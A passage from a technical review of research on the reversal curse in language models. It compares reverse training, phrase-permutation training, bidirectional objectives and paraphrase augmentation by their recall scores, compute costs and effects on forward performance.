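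On names, random segments also scored higher than the detector, with 96.3% against 85.0% in the smaller model and 99.0% against 89.7% in the larger one. The cue is easier to read in these copies, and the changing cuts give the model more varied text, but the experiments do not show which of these matters. Forward recall barely fell. In the smaller model, it stayed at 77.3% for facts that put the name first and fell from 98.3% to 97.7% for facts that put the description first.

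The invented biographies gave similar results. When the question listed all six attributes, the model trained with random segment reversal gave the correct full name 99.8% of the time on the template biographies and 98.9% on those written by Llama, both about one percentage point higher than with entity-preserving reversal. When the question listed only three attributes, random segment reversal did worse than entity-preserving reversal on the template biographies (80.7% against 87.8%) but much better on the Llama biographies (94.9% against 78.7%).

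The difference was largest when models learned the biographies first and practised on questions afterwards. In that setting, entity-preserving reversal scored 23.2% on the Llama biographies with three attributes, while random-segment reversal scored 84.2%. Much of the two-stage procedure's weakness may therefore come from how the copies were reversed rather than from the late practice, although random-segment reversal reached only 37.6% on the template biographies.

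### Why descriptions behave differently from names

Models find descriptions harder to recall than names partly because descriptions are longer. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests another reason, that models tend to look up biographical facts by name. The study finetuned Llama-2 and Vicuna chat models on facts about fictitious celebrities and gave them multiple-choice questions. Models could use the facts to choose the right option if they had learned them with the name first, but stayed near chance if the description had come first, even after 20 passes through the training data instead of 3.

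The researchers then asked the models to write the relevant fact before choosing. The finetuned models began that fact with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, even when the question gave a description and the names appeared only among the options. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When asked to match that description with a name, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, was the composer.

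If models start from names, a sentence that leads only from description to name leaves out the direction they use most, and adding a copy with the name first supplies it. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* suggests rewriting training documents to put names first, but its experiments tested only longer training and practice questions, and neither helped with the original facts. It also reports that models trained on both orders mostly master the one that starts from the name. That fits poorly with the 7-billion-parameter model's completion scores. After random segment reversal, the model recalled 99% of names from descriptions and 70% of descriptions from names.

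### Separating word order from the wording of the relation

Guo and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University, call their method semantic-aware permutation training (SPT). Before building it, they tested whether models fail reverse questions because of the order of the names or because they cannot infer the inverse relation, such as "child" from "father". They took 1,513 real celebrity-parent pairs and finetuned Llama-7B on them four times, each time with a different sentence form. With A as the child and B as the parent, the forms were "A's father is B", "A is B's child", "B is A's father" and "B's child is A", with "mother" where appropriate.

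They asked each model eight forms of question. Four named the child and asked for the parent, and four did the opposite. In each group, two questions used "father" or "mother" and two used "child". The wording also varied, as in "Who is A's father?" and "A's father is whom?" A model that cannot invert relations should fail whenever the question uses a different relation word from the training sentence, while a model that depends on name order should fail whenever the question gives the name that came second in that sentence.

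The results clearly favour name order as the explanation. The model trained on "A's father is B" correctly answered 92% to 94% of questions that gave A and used the word "child", but only 2% to 10% of questions that gave B, regardless of the relation word. The other three models showed the same pattern. The model trained on "A is B's child" seems to be an exception because it correctly answered only 63% to 79% of questions about A's father or mother, but this is because the training sentence does not specify which parent B is. Zhu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with small models and invented families, so the result holds in two different settings.

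### Step-by-step prompting and token reversal

Guo and colleagues next tried to fix the problem without further training. They put five worked examples in the prompt, each of which stated a fact in its training order and then restated it in the order of the question. For a model trained on "A's father is B" and asked for B's child, the examples followed the pattern "A's father is B. A is B's child." They wrote a separate set of examples for each of the 32 combinations of model and question so that prompting would work as well as possible.

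The worked examples did not help that model with reverse questions. On "Who is B's child?", it scored 5.8% with the examples and 6.2% without them. The examples did help with the wording of the relation, raising its score on "Whose child is A?" from 92.5% to 99.9%.

This failure occurs because the recalled fact has to begin with A, which is the answer the model cannot find. The worked examples also allowed only one guess, whereas the reasoning that helped GPT-5 in the tests by Calderon and colleagues could cover several candidates.

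Guo and colleagues also tried token reversal. Each time a sentence came up in training, it was equally likely to appear in normal order or fully reversed between a pair of tags. Reverse recall stayed between 2% and 15%, and reached at most 18% in a variant where each token kept its original position number. Token reversal also reduced forward recall, for example from 94–99% to 89–93% in the model trained on "B is A's father". Guo and colleagues suggest that moving consecutive tokens confuses the model. A more specific explanation is that the model learns names backwards from these reversed copies, too.

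### Reordering phrases

SPT keeps phrases whole by prompting Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on Llama, to divide each sentence into the smallest units that carry meaning, without adding or deleting words. The prompt includes four worked examples, with phrases such as "about being the best-selling author", "of the self-help book," and "Lacey Donnelly lives life". If Vicuna fails to divide a sentence, the program cuts it into two-word chunks.

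During training, each sentence appears in one of three orders, with a probability of one third for each. The phrases keep their normal order, run in reverse, or appear in a random order. One pair of tags surrounds reversed sentences and a different pair surrounds shuffled ones. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the rearranged text. If z₁, …, z_M are the phrases in their new order and x(i, t) is token t of phrase zᵢ, the model minimises

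L = − Σᵢ Σₜ log P(x(i, t) | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, x(i, 1), …, x(i, t − 1))

The model predicts each token from all the phrases that now come before it and the earlier tokens in its own phrase. It can therefore learn to produce the source after the target while keeping the source's tokens in normal order. At test time it receives ordinary questions with no tags.

SPT shows the model one version of each sentence per pass, whereas reverse training doubles the text. This keeps the amount of training the same, but the model sees each sentence in normal order in only about a third of the passes. SPT also uses a tag to separate shuffled text from normal text, which matches Kitouni and colleagues' finding that delimiters prevent wrong inferences about one-way relations.

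### Recall with SPT and its cost in forward accuracy

The table gives the range of scores, in per cent, over the four questions in each direction, for standard finetuning and for SPT.

| Training sentence | Child given, standard | Child given, SPT | Parent given, standard | Parent given, SPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's father is B | 92.5–99.8 | 94.4–97.8 | 2.4–9.7 | 94.9–95.8 |
| A is B's child | 62.9–98.9 | 68.0–98.4 | 1.1–1.5 | 92.1–95.2 |
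| B is A's father | 2.0–6.5 | 78.2–90.1 | 94.2–98.7 | 84.6–92.1 |
| B's child is A | 0.7–1.3 | 63.3–97.1 | 98.2–99.3 | 95.4–97.4 |

SPT raised reverse recall from under 10% to about 95% for the two kinds of sentence that begin with the child. Results were less even for sentences that begin with the parent. The lowest scores, near 63%, again came from questions about a father or mother after training that mentioned only a "child".

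Forward recall fell most in the model trained on "B is A's father", by 6 to 10 points depending on the question. The model trained on "B's child is A" lost 2 to 3 points. Guo and colleagues describe the forward losses as not significant, which is fair for most of the models but understates the loss in the "B is A's father" model.

A second dataset consists of questions and their answers. The model learned 100 pairs in one order, along with 2,000 examples that covered both orders for other pairs. With standard finetuning, it answered 100% of the 100 pairs correctly in the trained order and 3% in the opposite order. With SPT, it answered 90% and 87%. This is a large improvement overall, but a drawback for anyone who needs the forward answers to be reliable.

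### Comparison with a bidirectional training method

Lv and colleagues had already proposed a remedy that changes the training objective instead of the text. Their method, BICO, lets each token draw on context from both sides during finetuning. It hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to restore them. Half of the training steps use ordinary next-token prediction so that the model keeps its ability to write. After finetuning, it generates text from left to right as usual.

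Guo and colleagues compared SPT's scores on the fictitious celebrities with BICO's published ones. They scored names by exact match and descriptions by BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences the output shares with the correct text.

| Method | Name, forward (%) | Description, forward (BLEU) | Name, reverse (%) | Description, reverse (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
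| BICO | 99.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 21.0 |
| SPT | 100.0 | 84.3 | 100.0 | 83.9 |

A BLEU score of about 20 is a failure here, because a model with no reverse recall also reaches it. By exact match, BICO produced only 1.0% of the descriptions. SPT's reverse score nearly equals its forward score. The comparison is not tightly controlled, because Lv and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and used batches of 4 examples, while SPT used batches of 128. These differences might explain part of the gap in names, but probably not the gap of more than 60 BLEU points in descriptions.

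Lv and colleagues suggest that BICO fails on descriptions because a pre-trained model treats a name as having many correct descriptions. For example, it could describe Joe Biden as "a car enthusiast" or "the American president". Kitouni and colleagues offer a different explanation for such failures. If a method hides a small, fixed share of tokens, it almost never hides a long answer completely, so the model rarely has to produce the answer without seeing part of it. This explanation fits BICO's failure on descriptions. By the same reasoning, though, BICO should also struggle with names of several tokens, but it recalls 68% of them.

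Lv and colleagues declined to compare against SPT. They argue that reordered text may leak the test answers, because it contains the facts in the tested order. They also say that such text leads the model to memorise reversed data without improving its reasoning. Both objections are about what the scores mean, not whether SPT restores recall. Both objections apply equally to random segment reversal.

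### What phrases and shuffling each contribute

SPT cuts text at phrase boundaries and adds a shuffled order. Guo and colleagues tested the choice of boundaries by replacing phrases with chunks of a fixed number of words. These are the reverse scores with all three orders in equal shares, after 3 passes over the celebrity data instead of the 10 in the comparison with BICO.

| Chunks | Names (%) | Descriptions (BLEU) | Question-answer pairs (%) |
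|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18.3 | 23.0 | 10 |
| 2 words | 58.7 | 29.5 | 19 |
| 3 words | 89.7 | 37.4 | 32 |
| 4 words | 95.3 | 49.6 | 20 |
| 5 words | 96.7 | 44.0 | 52 |
| Phrases | 95.3 | 72.1 | 87 |

When the answer is a name, splitting text into phrases works no better than splitting it into fixed chunks of four or five words. For longer answers, phrases beat the best fixed length by 22.5 BLEU points on descriptions and 35 percentage points on question-answer pairs. They kept a clear lead when Guo and colleagues used only two orders. Phrases also remove the need to search for the best fixed length, which differs between datasets.

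However, the fixed chunks never exceed five words, which is shorter than most descriptions. Guo and colleagues did not test random segments of up to 25 tokens, which can hold an entire description. The ablation shows that phrases beat short chunks of fixed length, but leaves open whether splitting text with a 13-billion-parameter assistant works better than cutting it at random. The published scores do not settle this either, because both methods recall nearly all names, and Golovneva and colleagues scored descriptions by exact match while Guo and colleagues used BLEU.

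The table helps judge the shuffled order by comparing mixtures of normal, reversed and shuffled sentences, all cut into phrases. The last column gives forward accuracy on the question-answer pairs, and the other scores are for reverse questions.

| Normal / reversed / shuffled | Names (%) | Descriptions (BLEU) | Pairs, reverse (%) | Pairs, forward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ / 0 / ½ | 88.3 | 53.3 | 78 | 93 |
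| ½ / ½ / 0 | 90.0 | 57.5 | 81 | 91 |
| ½ / ¼ / ¼ | 96.3 | 60.8 | 80 | 91 |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 95.3 | 72.1 | 87 | 90 |
| ¼ / ½ / ¼ | 98.7 | 61.6 | 89 | 81 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the equal mixture's high scores to the greater variety that comes from using three orders. Compared with normal and reversed text alone, the mixture gains about 15 BLEU points on descriptions, 5 points on names and 6 on question-answer pairs. But the share of normal text also falls from a half to a third, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. When the normal share stays at a half, replacing some reversed sentences with shuffled ones adds 6 points on names and 3 on descriptions, but lowers the score on question-answer pairs by 1 point.

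Shuffling could plausibly help with descriptions. The assistant often cuts a description into several phrases, which a fully reversed copy puts in the wrong order and a shuffled copy sometimes puts in the right order. But the score of 72.1 is well above the roughly 61 that both neighbouring mixtures reached, and Guo and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so some of that peak may be chance. The evidence for keeping phrases whole is much stronger than for shuffling them.

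The last column shows that replacing normal sentences, instead of adding copies, lowers forward accuracy on the pairs. Accuracy falls from 100% with only normal text to about 90% when half or a third of the text is normal, and to 81% when a quarter is.

### From short sentences to long documents

Golovneva and colleagues object that SPT has worked only in finetuning on short sentences. They say it can therefore help only with the facts in those sentences, and that it is unknown whether it would work on the long documents used in pre-training. They add that the division into phrases depends on the assistant and its prompt, which could make the reordered text harder to predict, and that segmentation takes extra compute.

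Reverse training shares SPT's limit to finetuned facts, since it also needs a reversed copy of each new fact. A more serious difference is the compute SPT needs to segment text. By a common estimate, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on it. Vicuna-13B processes each token once as input and again as output, which takes about 52 billion operations per token, compared with 42 billion for one training pass of a 7-billion-parameter model. Finetuning spreads this compute over 10 to 30 passes through the same sentences. Pre-training uses most text only about once, so segmentation would take more compute than the training itself, whereas cutting at random takes almost none.

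## Reverse training in pre-training: recall, compute and forward performance

Reversed copies in a finetuning set help only with the facts in that set. To extend reverse recall to all the facts a model has learned, a developer would have to reverse the pre-training text, which supplies most of them. Golovneva and colleagues did this with 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. Other groups have since trained models on reversed text, but none appears to have repeated this experiment at a similar scale.

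### The runs and their baselines

Each reverse-trained model was trained on 1 trillion tokens of text in normal order and the same trillion reversed. The data-matched baseline was trained on that trillion in normal order only. The compute-matched baseline was trained on 2 trillion tokens in normal order, so it received as much training as the reverse-trained models but on twice as much text.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over a trillion tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 1.4 billion × 1 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²¹, operations. The last row of the table describes a hypothetical run that nobody carried out.

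| Run | Distinct text (tokens) | Forward tokens | Reversed tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-matched | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | none | 8.4 × 10²¹ |
| Compute-matched | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | none | 16.8 × 10²¹ |
| Reverse-trained | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 16.8 × 10²¹ |
| Two forward passes (not run) | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | none | 16.8 × 10²¹ |

The group trained three reverse models. One used token reversal, and another used random segments of up to 25 tokens. The third, labelled "entity*", used entity-preserving reversal for only 5% of the text, to save compute, and plain word reversal for the other 95%. The researchers did not train a model on either of these two types alone, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

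### Naming celebrities and their parents

The recall test used real celebrities. The models completed sentences such as "The mother of [celebrity] is" and "The child of [parent] is", after two worked examples and without any finetuning. The researchers sampled up to ten answers to each question and counted it as correct if any of them contained the right name. These are the percentages of correct answers:

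| Pre-training | Parent named, 1 sample | Parent named, 10 samples | Celebrity named, 1 sample | Celebrity named, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-matched | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Data-matched | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Token reversal | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Entity* | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Random segments | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 6.6 |

When asked to name the celebrity, which is the reverse direction, the entity* model scored four times as high as the compute-matched baseline with one sample and more than twice as high with ten. The two baselines scored 0.8% and 0.9%, so doubling the amount of normal text hardly helped. One would expect this if most of the extra text also mentions the celebrity first.

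The scores are still very low. Even with ten tries, the entity* model failed on nine parents out of ten. Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the models, limited pre-training and the lack of finetuning. Forward recall was just as poor, so the models probably never learned most of these facts in either direction. Reverse recall was still rising at the last checkpoint, which suggests longer training would have raised it further.

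The increase in reverse recall is probably not due to chance. If the test had about 1,500 questions in each direction, like the original celebrity set, the entity* model named about 54 celebrities on the first try and the compute-matched baseline about 14. The forward differences are much less certain. Golovneva and colleagues point out that every reverse model named more parents than the data-matched baseline, but the one-sample scores of 0.4% and 0.8% would be about 6 and 12 correct answers, and each model was trained only once.

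Surprisingly, the entity* model did better than the random-segment model. Random segments had given higher reverse recall in finetuning. In pre-training, they kept many names whole throughout the corpus, whereas the entity* mixture protected names in only 5% of it. If that 5% was sampled document by document, a fact that appears in a single document had a 5% chance of getting an entity-preserving copy. A fact would need to appear in at least 14 documents for the chance to exceed one half.

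This may be because finetuning splits each fact many times in different places, while pre-training on a single reversed copy splits it only once, so one bad split can make the fact unusable. But this can't fully explain why protecting names in so little text was enough. The word-reversed copies may also have helped, although they hardly worked in finetuning.

### Recall from Wikipedia passages

Celebrity questions cover a single kind of relation. Kitouni and colleagues built a broader test, WikiReversal, from Wikipedia passages annotated with entities and their relations. They kept a relation only if the passage mentioned its source before its target and that type of relation occurred at least 500 times. They then used templates to generate a question in each direction. For a passage about an Italian financier, for example, the forward question is "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and the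 reverse question is "Who was born in Laurino?"

The training set contained all the passages and 80% of the questions in both directions. The test used the remaining questions, so the model had to find the answers in what it remembered of the passages. These are the percentages of exact matches:

| Model | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, 100 million parameters | 14 | 4.3 |
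| Mistral 7B, finetuned | 21 | 5.2 |
| Masking objective, fixed share of tokens hidden | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Masking objective, random share of tokens hidden | 11 | 7.9 |

Mistral's reverse score was about the same at the start and end of finetuning. Training on the passages therefore taught it almost nothing in that direction, and its 5.2% score probably reflects facts that already appeared in reverse order in its pre-training text.

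Token reversal did not fix this, although Kitouni and colleagues give no scores for it. Since they did not run entity-preserving reversal, their WikiReversal results do not cover the better forms of reverse training.

Reverse scores on this test are also low partly because a pre-trained model can give a true answer and still get no credit, a problem unrelated to word order. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by checking that each had only one answer within the dataset, but many people have been born in Laurino, and more than one person holds the title of Grand Ayatollah.

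A second version of the test suggests that long passages are an obstacle. In this version, a model may be trained on the forward question about a fact and tested on the reverse question, or the other way round. The model trained with a random share of tokens hidden scored 66% forward and 46% in reverse, far above its 11% and 7.9% in the first version. It could now learn the fact from a short question and answer instead of extracting it from a passage. The next-token model improved to 28% forward but scored only 6.2% in reverse, because a forward question still mentions the source first.

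### How hard reversed text is to learn

Reversed text takes up half of a reverse-trained model's training, so it matters how hard that text is to predict. The chain rule of probability implies that a text is in principle exactly as hard to predict backwards as forwards.

In practice, language models predict text slightly better forwards than backwards. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, found that this difference was very consistent across languages, model sizes and training times. They explain it by sparsity and computational complexity. For instance, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. A text that gives the primes first and the product last is therefore easier to predict forwards for any model with limited computing power, even though the information is the same in both directions.

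In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured the difference in larger models. They trained pairs of models with 2 or 8 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, one model in each pair on normal text and the other on text with every document reversed. The backward models' final training loss was 2.1% to 2.4% higher. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, the loss was 2.138 for the backward model and 2.087 for the forward model.

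Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took the same approach with 435 billion tokens in *LEDOM*, training models with 2 and 7 billion parameters only on token-reversed text. The LEDOM models learned more slowly than forward models with the same design and data, and their final loss was higher. The researchers argue that the earlier part of a text helps more in predicting the next word than the later part does in predicting the previous one, because people write causes before effects and declare things before using them.

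LEDOM's test scores suggest a much larger handicap than the losses do. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, in per cent:

| Test | Forward model | LEDOM |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57.28 | 39.06 |
| NQ-Open (questions from web searches) | 19.25 | 14.27 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 67.06 | 62.41 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 65.69 | 37.77 |
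| HumanEval (writing programs) | 13.41 | 1.22 |

Part of this gap comes from how Yin and colleagues had to test the model. LEDOM reads backwards and needs the question before it can produce an answer, so in normal reading order each test text has the answer before the question, which is rare in ordinary text. LEDOM's BoolQ score is below chance, which suggests trouble with the format as well as missing knowledge. The loss figures are a better guide to how hard reversed text is to learn.

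Yin and colleagues also write that LEDOM resolves the reversal curse, but their evidence is one example, in which the model supplied "J.K. Rowling" before "is the author of Harry Potter". A model trained only backwards should have the opposite problem. It is trained to predict the source from the target but never the target from the source, so it should fail on questions that a forward model answers easily. Zhang and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as graphs of the same facts with the arrows pointing in opposite directions.

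*Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with the Llama-2 7B architecture from scratch on both normal and token-reversed text. The losses on the two kinds of text fell along almost identical curves in English and three other languages. This does not necessarily conflict with the Apple results, since a gap of 2% is hard to see on a loss curve. When the researchers instead trained a model on reversed text after normal pre-training, its loss on that text fell quickly but stayed higher than its loss on normal text. Including reversed copies from the start may therefore be better than adding them at the end.

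Golovneva and colleagues also found that training loss was higher for their reverse-trained models than for the baselines, by a constant amount. This doesn't show that reversal harmed forward prediction, because the reverse-trained models' loss averages over normal and reversed text, while the baselines' loss covers only normal text. If loss were 2% higher on reversed text than on normal text, the average would be about 1% higher even if forward prediction were unaffected. The reverse-trained models had also trained on only half as much normal text as a baseline at the same token count. Separate losses for the two directions would show whether reversal did any harm, but the researchers plotted only the combined loss.

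### Scores on standard benchmarks

The best evidence about forward performance comes from nine standard tests of reading, common sense and knowledge. The table gives each model's average and its scores on three of the tests, in per cent.

| Pre-training | Average of nine | BoolQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-matched | 49.4 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 67.6 |
| Random segments | 48.8 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 67.6 |
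| Token reversal | 48.1 | 63.7 | 45.1 | 65.7 |
| Entity* | 47.6 | 62.7 | 45.5 | 65.1 |
| Data-matched | 47.5 | 60.5 | 44.5 | 64.2 |

None of the reverse-trained models did worse on average than the data-matched baseline. The random-segment model beat it on seven of the nine tests and by 1.3 points on average, about two-thirds of what the compute-matched baseline gained from a second trillion tokens of new text. Reversing random segments keeps long stretches of normal word order, so the model gets more practice with ordinary English than from the other kinds of reversal.

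The entity* model had the highest reverse recall, but its forward performance improved by only 0.1 points, which is too little to be meaningful. The method with the largest forward benefit had less than half as much reverse recall at one sample. Golovneva and colleagues conclude that reverse training is generally useful when data is limited, but neither model's results fully support this on their own.

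### The missing control

The data-matched baseline had half as much training as the reverse-trained models, so its lower scores might be due only to less training. A fair test for a developer with just one trillion tokens would compare reverse training with a second forward pass over the same text. Golovneva and colleagues did not run this control, but research on repeated data allows an estimate of the result.

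Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on repeated text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Up to four passes, repetition made no significant difference to downstream tasks either. They fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

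D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of extra passes, and R\* is a constant of about 15. With U at 1 trillion and one extra pass, D′ is 1.97 trillion, so the second pass is worth 97% as much as new text.

Newer measurements agree. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with two baselines of the same kind that Golovneva and colleagues used. They found that a token in a second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. They also measured how much higher the loss is than with new text at equal compute:

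ΔL ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = R × N / U

Here N is the number of parameters, and ΔL is in bits per byte, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for two passes over a trillion tokens, z is 0.0014 and ΔL is about 0.00002. The smallest difference that the experiments could reliably detect was 0.002, about 100 times larger.

Two forward passes should therefore have produced nearly the same model as 2 trillion new tokens. If the benchmark average rises with the logarithm of the amount of useful text, the missing control would have scored between 49.2 and 49.4, about half a point above random segments and more than 1.5 points above entity*. This estimate extrapolates beyond the measured range, since Chai and Xiong's main grid stops at 300 training tokens per parameter and this run would have about 1,430. But repeated text kept more of its value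 as that ratio rose, so the estimate is probably not too high.

On ordinary tasks, then, the advantage over the data-matched baseline probably comes from the extra training, and a second pass over the text in forward order would have produced a larger one. Extra training is much less likely to explain the gain in reverse recall, because another pass in the same order is unlikely to help more than a trillion new tokens did, and those raised reverse recall by only 0.1 points at one sample.

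### When text has to last for many passes

Repeating training data eventually stops helping. Chai and Xiong define a critical number of passes over the data, beyond which repeated tokens are worth on average less than half as much as new ones. This number is four to five when a model trains on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. If the amount of text is fixed, larger models reach their lowest loss after fewer passes. With 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

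In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reversal under such conditions, with a 150-million-parameter model and only 75 million tokens of web text. Each time a sample came up, it had an equal chance of appearing in normal or token-reversed order, and a special token marked the direction. They measured loss on new text in normal order. The table gives the lowest loss each method reached.

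| Training | Lowest loss | Passes at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text only | 4.015 | 16 |
| One-quarter reversed | 3.942 | 24 |
| Half reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| 15% of input tokens replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Half reversed, 5% of tokens replaced, more distant targets | 3.805 | 68 |

Unlike the larger experiment, this one shows the effect of adding backward passes while keeping the number of forward passes about the same. After 32 passes with half the text reversed, the model had read each sample about 16 times forwards and 16 times backwards. The standard model was at its best after 16 forward passes, and more forward passes made it worse. Adding 16 backward passes instead lowered the loss by 0.105. Reversal therefore improves ordinary forward prediction when text is this scarce.

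Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while training the model to predict the original text, worked better than reversal and lowered the loss by 0.174. The best result came from combining a lower replacement rate with reversal and sometimes having the model predict a token several places ahead. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, report a similar benefit from randomly masking input tokens, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. A developer who cares only about forward performance therefore has simpler options than reversal. Chen and colleagues did not test reverse recall, but token reversal would probably have produced little of it.

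### The cost of finding names

Entity-preserving reversal needs a name detector as well as the extra training. The detector runs on the text without training on it, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, instead of the six needed for training. The Flair detector builds on a language model with roughly 300 million parameters, excluding its vocabulary table, so it takes 0.6 billion operations per token, compared with 8.4 billion for training the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

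The detector can also read up to 64 tokens of context on each side of a sentence. With full context, a 25-token sentence becomes a 153-token input, and detection requires about 3.7 billion operations per token of the corpus. For a trillion tokens, detection would take between 0.6 × 10²¹ and 3.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 4% to 22% of the reverse-trained model's 16.8 × 10²¹. Processing only 5% of the text reduces this to about 1% or less. Detection may take more machine time than these operation counts imply, because short sentences use the hardware inefficiently.

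The compute used for detection matters less for larger models, since the detector stays the same size. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 420 billion operations per token, so even the higher estimate for detection is less than 1% of one training pass. A developer could also reuse the labelled corpus for several models. Saving compute was a sensible reason to limit detection in the 1.4-billion-parameter experiment, but it would be a weak reason with a large model.

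Reversing random segments requires no detector, but the segment markers make each reversed copy about 8% longer. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this adds about 0.65 billion operations per token, which is about the same as the lower estimate for detection.

### When reversal pays

Reverse training doubles the number of tokens, whereas SPT and Chen and colleagues' method replace some forward passes with reordered ones. This difference is partly a matter of description. If a developer has 1 trillion tokens of text and enough compute to train on 2 trillion, one forward pass plus one reversed pass is the same as a two-pass run with the second pass reversed. The more important questions are how much forward training the model loses and how much that training would have helped. In finetuning, SPT reduced forward accuracy by up to 10 points.

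A developer who wants the best general model should use fresh text when it is available. The compute-matched baseline beat all three reverse-trained models on the benchmark average, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. When the text must be reused for two to four passes, plain repetition is probably still better than reversal for forward performance. Reversal starts to help on ordinary tasks only when text is so scarce that further forward passes add little or do harm.

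Reverse recall is a separate reason to reverse text, because forward text, whether new or repeated, does little to restore it. In the 1.4-billion-parameter experiment, though, the entity* model took a trillion tokens of training to answer about 3 more questions per 100 on the first try. If most of this gain came from the 5% of text with names kept whole, a developer could reverse only that part and increase training compute by 5% instead of 100%. Choosing fact-rich documents, such as encyclopedia articles, might make those tokens more useful still. Nobody has tested either idea in pre-training.

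## Restating facts in ordinary language: paraphrases and written-out reversals

A developer can also add ordinary sentences that restate the same facts. Some restatements keep the source first, as in "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the target first, as in "'A Journey Through Time' is a film by Daphne Barrington". Researchers call both kinds data augmentation, and two groups that added different kinds reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about it. Berglund and colleagues write that augmentation does not alleviate the reversal curse, while Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, report that it almost removes the curse.

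### Paraphrases that keep the source first

Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases all kept the order of the original fact. Their run with 40,000 documents gave each fact 100 wordings instead of 30, but reverse recall was still zero. Forward recall of names was 99.9%. Forward recall of descriptions was only 9.8%, perhaps because a model that has seen more wordings is less likely to reproduce the exact one that the scoring requires.

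The researchers also tried to teach Llama-1 7B a single fact, using 30 wordings of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, each repeated 50 times. They used prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Over ten runs, the model then predicted the reversed completion almost equally well after the right description and after descriptions from other facts.

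Work on influence functions, which estimate how much one training example changes a model's output, suggests why more paraphrases do not help. As Berglund and colleagues describe it, Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters to find which examples make a model continue A with B. Examples in which A comes before B had far more influence than examples in which B comes first, which seemed to help only by making B more likely regardless of what came before it. Even a hundred paraphrases in the wrong order therefore have very little effect. This agrees with the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that training must make the model predict the source from the target, which a source-first paraphrase never does.

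### Showing other facts in both orders

Writing out reversals for only some facts would take less work, and a model might learn the general rule from them and apply it to the rest. Half of the 3,600 training documents in the main experiment by Berglund and colleagues were meant to teach this rule. They covered 30 facts, each stated name-first in 30 documents and description-first in 30 others. The model still could not reverse the facts it had seen in only one order.

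Another experiment by the same group had a much higher share of two-way examples. It used 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". The training data gave each pair as an instruction that put the answer first, "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". For 1,000 of the pairs, it also included the plain question followed by its answer. The researchers tested the models on the other 100. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all scored below 7%, and the researchers attributed even that to chance, since the answers tend to resemble one another. When the instructions put the question first, the same models scored above 80%.

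Ten two-way examples for every one-way example were therefore not enough. Golovneva and colleagues found the same result with a small model trained from scratch on a symbolic task that included 5,000 pairs in both directions. At least in these settings, reversing some of the facts in the training data does not teach a model to reverse the others.

### Reworded and shuffled biographies

The best evidence on rewording comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li built the biographies of invented people that the reverse-training experiments later used, and they made sixteen versions of the text. Some versions had several biographies per person, written from different sentence templates. Some had the sentences in random order, and some repeated the full name instead of using a pronoun.

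Varying the biographies greatly improved forward recall. Models first learned the biographies and then practised on questions about half of the people. On questions about the other half, such as where a person was born, their average accuracy was 9.7% when each person had one biography and more than 96.6% when each had five, reworded and shuffled.

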